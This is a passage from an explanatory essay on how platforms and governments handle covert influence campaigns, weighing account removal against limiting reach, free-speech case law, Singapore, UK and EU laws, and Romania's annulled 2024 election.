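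The comparison also shows that operators come back. The agency was running new networks two years after platforms had exposed its earlier accounts, and the user behind Anthropic's Kenyan case had already been caught on OpenAI's platform. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that Storm-1516, which he and Warren had followed since 2023, had released new stories the week before. These operators can still lose followers and some time when platforms remove their accounts. Nobody has published a comparison of the same operators' audiences before and after a series of removals, so it isn't clear how much they lose.

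Removing accounts can also leave an operation's results in place. VKontakte, for example, deleted fake accounts but kept most of their engagement. A story can also outlast the account that posted it when AI assistants repeat it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated claims from it. A voter who asked one of these tools about Talarico could have received the accusation without seeing the account that posted it, and suspending that account wouldn't correct the answer. Google and Microsoft would have to recognise that the claim was false, or at least that its source was unreliable.

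## Whether limiting reach is compatible with free expression

A platform that finds the bridge campaign's 200 fake residents must decide what to do about them and about the real residents who shared their posts. It can remove accounts and posts, or leave everything up and show it to fewer people. Reducing reach seems easier to reconcile with free expression because everyone can still post. *Amplification and Its Discontents* (Keller, 2021) quotes the best-known version of this idea, from Renée DiResta in 2018: "Free speech is not the same as free reach." Keller, a former Google lawyer, agrees that private platforms may treat speech and reach differently but argues that American governments mostly may not.

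### The argument for limiting reach

For covert campaigns, the argument has three premises:

- A right to speak is not a right to be amplified.
- Fake crowds are not extra speakers.
- A rule about conduct need not judge anyone's opinions.

If all three hold, a platform can limit a campaign's reach without silencing anybody or taking a side on the bridge.

The premise about amplification starts from the fact that a ranked feed has to put some posts above others, so nobody can have a right to the top place. Elon Musk announced a policy along these lines for Twitter (now X) in November 2022. In an April 2023 update, Twitter called the policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach" and described it as making posts that break its rules harder to find.

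*Amplified Speech*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, defends the premise on philosophical grounds. It compares a man who wears a slogan against an oil company on his jacket with the company's chief executive, who spends $100,000 on advertisements. Both express a view, but people don't need an audience of millions to form their own beliefs, have others recognise them or take part in politics. The article argues that beyond a certain size, an audience matters mainly for its effect on public debate, so the law may limit it to protect that debate.

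The article defines "mass amplification" in the United States as reaching a few million people or more. Rally Forge's posts reached that many, but most influence operations reach far fewer, so this defence wouldn't justify limiting them. The defence is also an argument for changing American law, which, according to the article, protects a speaker's right to reach as large a willing audience as they can by private means.

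The premise about fake crowds fits influence operations better. The consortium and its agency have a right to argue for the bridge, but the commuting nurse is an invented persona with no rights of her own. If a platform removes her, the agency can still post under its own name. *Computational Propaganda* (DiResta, The Yale Review, 2018) describes how bots and invented personas can push a topic onto a platform's trending list, an effect known as "manufactured consensus". People who run such accounts may still call their removal censorship. *Algorithmic Megaphones and Free Speech* (Berkman Klein Center, 2018) mentions that creators of fake accounts had adopted this complaint to fight Facebook's takedowns.

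Schroeder and colleagues rely on the premise about conduct to avoid needing an arbiter of truth. A ban on posing as 200 people applies equally to supporters and opponents of the bridge. Twitter's policy, however, did not depend on this premise. Its 2023 update applied first to posts that might break the rule on hateful conduct, which the company could judge only by reading them. The slogan about speech and reach therefore fits a rule about content just as well as one about conduct.

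### When hardly anyone sees a post

Critics reply that a post nobody sees is barely speech. Under X's *Our range of enforcement options*, as it stood in June 2026, X can keep a post out of search results and trends, take it off both main timelines, or make it discoverable only on the author's profile. If a resident with 30 followers has a post limited to her profile, almost nobody will probably see it.

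American courts have accepted this reasoning when a government limits reach. Keller describes a federal rule that set tighter limits on what some political groups could put in a web page's title than in its text. An appeals court rejected the rule, remarking that discussing a candidate in the text "is of no use if no one reaches the website". In a case about pornography on cable television, the Supreme Court held that laws burdening speech because of its content must pass the same test as laws banning it.

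Keller also challenges lawmakers who see demotion as a compromise, arguing that if platforms can reliably recognise illegal speech, the law should make them remove it, and if they can't, they will demote lawful speech by mistake. This is a strong objection to a law, but a weaker one to a platform that briefly holds a post back while a reviewer checks it. Still, if X demotes the commuters' union's posts on the morning of the council's hearing and restores them the next day, the members have lost the audience they needed.

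### Demotion without notice

People notice when a platform deletes their post, but someone whose post gets 200 views instead of 1,000 may think it was dull and so not appeal. Twitter, now X, admitted in 2023 that, like other platforms, it had not been open about limiting posts. It promised to label limited posts publicly, but at first it did not guarantee that users who objected would get a reply or have their reach restored. X's current rules allow users to appeal a label.

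Users can't tell from a label on a post whether X is limiting their whole account. Engadget's *Twitter will label tweets limited due to hate policy violations* reports that the 2023 labels covered only individual posts. That September, X previewed a notice for users whose accounts it had given labels that might reduce their reach, but Fortune (2023) reported that the company gave no date for introducing it.

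Secrecy also hides a detector's mistakes from the platform. If X demotes innocent people without telling them, few will appeal, and X may conclude that its detector works well.

The case for secrecy is that notices also help operators. The bridge agency could compare the accounts that received a notice with those that didn't to work out what to change. It could also use a language model to write 200 convincing appeals. A platform can reduce the first problem by naming the rule it applied without revealing which signals led to the flag, but it would still need people to check many of the appeals.

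Public labels carry a separate risk because everyone else sees them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people can discredit one another with false accusations of being a bot, and a mistaken label would give such an accusation the platform's backing.

### Anonymity and association

The premise that fake crowds are not speakers is hard to reconcile with *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", although she had written them herself. Ohio fined her $100 for leaving out her name and address. The Supreme Court ruled for her and held that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets.

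McIntyre was one person writing as if she were a group, so a rule against every exaggeration of numbers would have applied to her too. The difference between one plural signature and 200 invented residents with biographies is obvious, but it is one of degree, and somebody has to decide where the limit lies. The case is also a reason not to make every account show its owner's name. A platform can limit how many accounts one person runs without publishing who that person is.

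In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), a case about freedom of association, Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. Members had faced threats and lost jobs when their membership became known. The Supreme Court ruled that the organisation could keep the lists private because exposure would discourage people from joining.

A coordination detector produces something like a membership list. If it groups the union's 400 members by their shared links and posting times, anyone who gets the results learns who acts with whom. A platform that uses the results only to look for fake accounts is doing something very different from what Alabama did, but it still holds a record that a government might want, especially in a country where joining a protest is dangerous. Deleting the results once reviewers have cleared a group would reduce the risk.

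### Four acts behind one slogan

"Limiting reach" can describe at least four things a platform might do about the bridge campaign, and the three premises don't support them equally.

| Act | What supports it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 200 fake residents | Fake crowds are not speakers; the rule concerns conduct | A mistake silences a real person completely |
| Stop counting the 2,000 rented accounts' likes | Fake crowds are not speakers; the rule concerns conduct | Some real people's likes may no longer count |
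| Demote the campaign's posts | Nobody has a right to amplification | Authors may not know, and the posts may contain other people's work |
| Demote real residents who reshared them | Nobody has a right to amplification | The residents exist and deceived nobody |

Removing an account stops it from posting, which is different from limiting its reach. If an account poses as a nurse, for example, removal is justified because the nurse doesn't exist, so the platform needs good evidence of that.

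Discounting fake engagement is the easiest measure to defend. A post with 50 real likes and 2,000 rented ones would be ranked on the 50, so it would keep all the support that readers had given it. X already does something like this. When it locks an account until the owner passes a check, such as confirming a phone number, it removes the account from follower counts, reposts and likes. Keller points out that people disagree about what an unamplified feed would look like. If operators have already distorted the ranking, the platform has to intervene to correct it.

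Demoting posts requires more care. Many of the campaign's posts link to accurate articles in the local paper. If the platform demotes every post with those links, it punishes the newspaper and its ordinary readers. It could instead demote only the fake accounts' posts, but then it may as well remove the accounts.

Demoting real people who reshared a network's post is the hardest measure to justify. They chose to share it and broke no rule against deception. The only remaining argument is that nobody has a right to amplification, which would justify demoting anyone. Yet demoting resharers could reduce reach the most, because reshares brought the 2020 networks most of their audience.

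A platform can inform these people instead. In January 2018 Twitter said it would email more than 677,000 Americans who had followed the Internet Research Agency's accounts or liked or retweeted their posts. A similar message to residents in the bridge campaign would let them delete the post or stand by it. The message would have to reach them before the vote to do much good.

Users can also choose to limit what they see. The optional "AI shields" that Schroeder and colleagues propose would let a user hide suspicious posts without affecting anyone else's feed. Keller likewise favours laws that give users more control over how platforms use personal data to rank posts. These proposals avoid many of the objections, provided that users make the choice themselves. If a platform turned the shield on by default and few people changed the setting, the effect would be much the same as ordinary demotion.

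### What X and Meta do now

In one respect, X's published rules are the opposite of what the argument for limiting reach supports. They provide for demotion mainly when a post's content breaks a rule, and for suspension when someone tries to manipulate the platform.

Meta has moved away from judging truth in the United States. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would stop using independent fact-checkers there, and the programme ended in April. Until then, when fact-checkers rated a post false, Facebook showed it to fewer people. Keller cites a Facebook experiment in which this reduced viewership by an average of 80%. Meta replaced the programme with its own version of Community Notes, which doesn't reduce a post's distribution. At the time, it kept its fact-checking partnerships in other countries.

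Meta kept its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour but revised the definition, and its August 2026 report shows it was still removing networks. Its separate spam policy still covers buying and selling engagement.

For American users, Meta stopped demoting posts for being false but kept removing accounts for covert coordination. Supporters of targeting coordination recommend this division, but Meta's choice isn't evidence that they are right. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. He announced the change less than two weeks before Donald Trump, a long-standing critic of the company's moderation, returned to office.

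### A platform's choice and a government's order

The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. If X demotes the union's posts, the members can appeal to X or leave, but they can't successfully sue it under the First Amendment. If a state orders X to demote the posts, the members can challenge the order in court.

The claim that ranking is speech matters because platforms have free-speech rights of their own. Keller concedes that the message a ranking conveys can be dull, such as a prediction that you will like a video. The main ruling on platforms' speech rights is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned 2021 laws in Florida and Texas restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Texas law prohibited them from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavouring a post because of its viewpoint.

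The U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had considered mainly Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage and had not worked out what else the laws covered. But a majority explained how the First Amendment applies to those feeds. It reasoned that a platform makes choices like a newspaper editor's when it uses its own standards to remove, label or demote posts. Texas could not override those choices to produce what it considered a better political balance.

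The majority left open the case of a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do, not to content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that the ruling clearly covers only decisions that enforce a platform's content and community guidelines. If so, discounting fake likes may have weaker protection than demoting a post for being false, because it expresses no view of the post. The neutrality that makes coordination rules attractive could make it harder for a platform to claim that enforcing them is speech. A platform could answer that its guidelines also ban fake accounts, and that it has chosen to offer a feed of real people.

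*Moody* also left unsettled whether states can require platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts, as both state laws did. One appeals court thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too great a burden, while another thought that platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to examine the question again.

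The U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) concerned a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. The government defended the law on the grounds that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users and secretly change what they saw.

Laws that target speech for its content normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to meet. It requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices unanimously upheld the law because of the data collection alone.

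The Supreme Court did not decide whether preventing secret manipulation would have justified the TikTok law, although the appeals court had accepted that reason, according to the Free Speech Center. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's decision not to endorse it. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", he wrote, adding that Americans may decide what to say in concert with a foreign adversary. The ruling therefore gives little help to a government that wants to order platforms to demote coordinated accounts. It also concerned control of a platform rather than the people posting on it. In January 2026 a joint venture in which ByteDance holds a minority stake took over TikTok's American business.

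Officials can also ask a platform to act without ordering it to. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it dismissed a challenge to federal officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs had not shown that those contacts caused their injuries. The line between a tip about fake accounts and a threat is still hard to draw, particularly when the official sending the tip also regulates the company.

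Keller discusses "circuit breaker" laws, which would cap how fast or how far any post can spread, without requiring anyone to judge whether it is true or coordinated. A cap might have slowed the bridge campaign's most popular post before it reached 70,000 views. But it would also slow breaking news, such as the video of George Floyd's death. Limits on how quickly accounts can grow would also favour people who already have large followings.

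The United States has no comprehensive law against covert online influence campaigns. According to the Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, it relies on individual prosecutions and state laws, such as California's, that require automated accounts to identify themselves. In January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state laws on AI, and its targets include these disclosure laws, according to the Review. In March the White House recommended against creating a new federal body to regulate AI.

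### Laws against falsehood and laws against covert conduct

Singapore and Britain each have one law aimed mainly at false statements and another at covert foreign activity. The European Union places duties on platforms instead.

| Law | What the authorities must establish | Who decides first | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2019 (online falsehoods) | A false statement of fact, and a public interest in acting | Any minister | Correction notice or removal |
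| Singapore, 2021 (foreign interference) | Suspected covert online activity for a foreign principal, and a public interest in acting | The home affairs minister | Blocked posts or accounts |
| UK false-communications offence | A knowingly false message, intended to cause non-trivial harm, without a reasonable excuse | A criminal court | A fine or short prison sentence |
| UK foreign-interference offence | Prohibited conduct linked to a foreign power, with an intended or reckless interference effect | A criminal court | Up to 14 years in prison |
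| EU Digital Services Act | That a very large platform failed to assess or reduce serious risks | The European Commission | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Singapore's 2019 law shows why many people worry about governments judging truth. Ministers issued the first correction order that November to Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had questioned the government's role in state investments. He had to add a correction notice to his post, but the post stayed up. People can appeal to the courts, but only after asking the minister to reconsider. The law doesn't cover opinions, so the government and its critics can also disagree about whether a post states a fact or an opinion.

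The same law also lets a minister have fake or automated accounts restricted for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", even if they posted nothing false. The term is Facebook's, and it entered Singaporean law less than a year after the company had explained it in a video.

The 2021 law goes further in this direction, because it can apply to content that is entirely true. In July 2024 the government used it to make five platforms block 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman. It said the accounts had coordinated their posts about Singapore's change of prime minister. The minister can act on only a suspicion of covert foreign activity, and appeals go to a special tribunal rather than the ordinary courts. The law avoids a ruling on truth, but people outside the government have little opportunity to test its claim about who was behind the accounts.

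Britain's false-communications offence is narrower than Singapore's falsehood law because prosecutors must prove what the sender knew and intended. In August 2024 a court jailed a man for three months for pretending in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him in Derby. The offence would cover little of the bridge campaign. The nurse's complaint about her commute, for example, is knowingly false, but whoever posted it did not intend to harm its readers.

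The foreign-interference offence covers misrepresenting one's identity or purpose, and presenting information misleadingly even if all of it is true. It could therefore cover much of what a truth classifier would miss. The required link to a foreign power protects purely domestic activists, but it also leaves out domestic operations. If the bridge consortium is British and no foreign power is involved, it doesn't commit this offence by running 200 fake residents.

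British law also requires platforms to look for foreign interference, since Parliament made it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act. A platform can see that accounts share a device, but it usually can't see who pays their owner or what the owner intends, so Keller's warning about over-enforcement applies. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned a law that made booksellers liable for obscene books they hadn't read, because frightened sellers would also stop stocking lawful ones. A platform facing a large fine may likewise remove a campaign by foreign students that it can't distinguish from one run by a foreign government.

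The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate every year, including risks from fake or automated accounts, and to reduce them. It doesn't make false statements illegal. Platforms choose many of the measures, so they have more freedom than they would under an order to delete particular posts. Critics can still object that a company under investigation may remove lawful posts to satisfy the European Commission.

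The act also addresses the objection about secret demotion more fully than American law does. A platform that demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules must normally tell the author why and offer a way to complain. An exception for deceptive bulk commercial spam does not cover political campaigns. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the act by restricting the visibility of Danny Mekić's account without properly explaining why. A detector had mistakenly flagged the account after he shared an article about a proposed EU law on child abuse material, and his right to an explanation gave him a way to prove the mistake.

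### Romania's annulled election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how much can depend on an allegation of coordination. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures for most of the campaign, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. He had been popular on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

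Two days later President Klaus Iohannis published intelligence summaries about the campaign. They described some 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, almost 800 of which had existed since 2016 with little activity. They also reported that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The summaries compared the methods with Russian operations elsewhere but gave no public evidence tying the accounts to the Russian state.

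The court annulled the whole election on 6 December, after Romanians abroad had begun voting in the second round. It found that the campaign had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage through undisclosed use of digital technology and undeclared money. It did not estimate how many votes this had changed.

Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the suspicious TikTok campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition. The party had paid for influencers to describe an ideal president without naming anyone, and many of the comments under their videos promoted Georgescu. The party said it had never meant to help him. The influencers were coordinated and paid, but that didn't establish whom the campaign was meant to help.

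The published evidence gave TikTok good reason to investigate the accounts and discount any fake engagement. Annulling the election was a far more serious step because it cancelled the votes of more than nine million people, nearly all of whom had deceived nobody. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, and should state precisely which violations it found and on what evidence. The Commission accepted that online campaigning could in principle justify an annulment, but noted that its effect on voters is hard to prove.

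Defenders of the court can reply that it had only two days before the second round, and that waiting for proof might have let an unlawful campaign decide the election. That is a serious argument, but it would also apply to any allegation that surfaced just before a vote, and a government that feared losing would have a reason to make such an allegation.

On 17 December 2024, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political advertising. Romania's authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won in May 2025. That September, prosecutors charged Georgescu, who denies wrongdoing, over an alleged plot against the constitutional order. They also described a Russian online campaign around the 2024 vote in more detail than the court had published when it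 cancelled the election nine months earlier.
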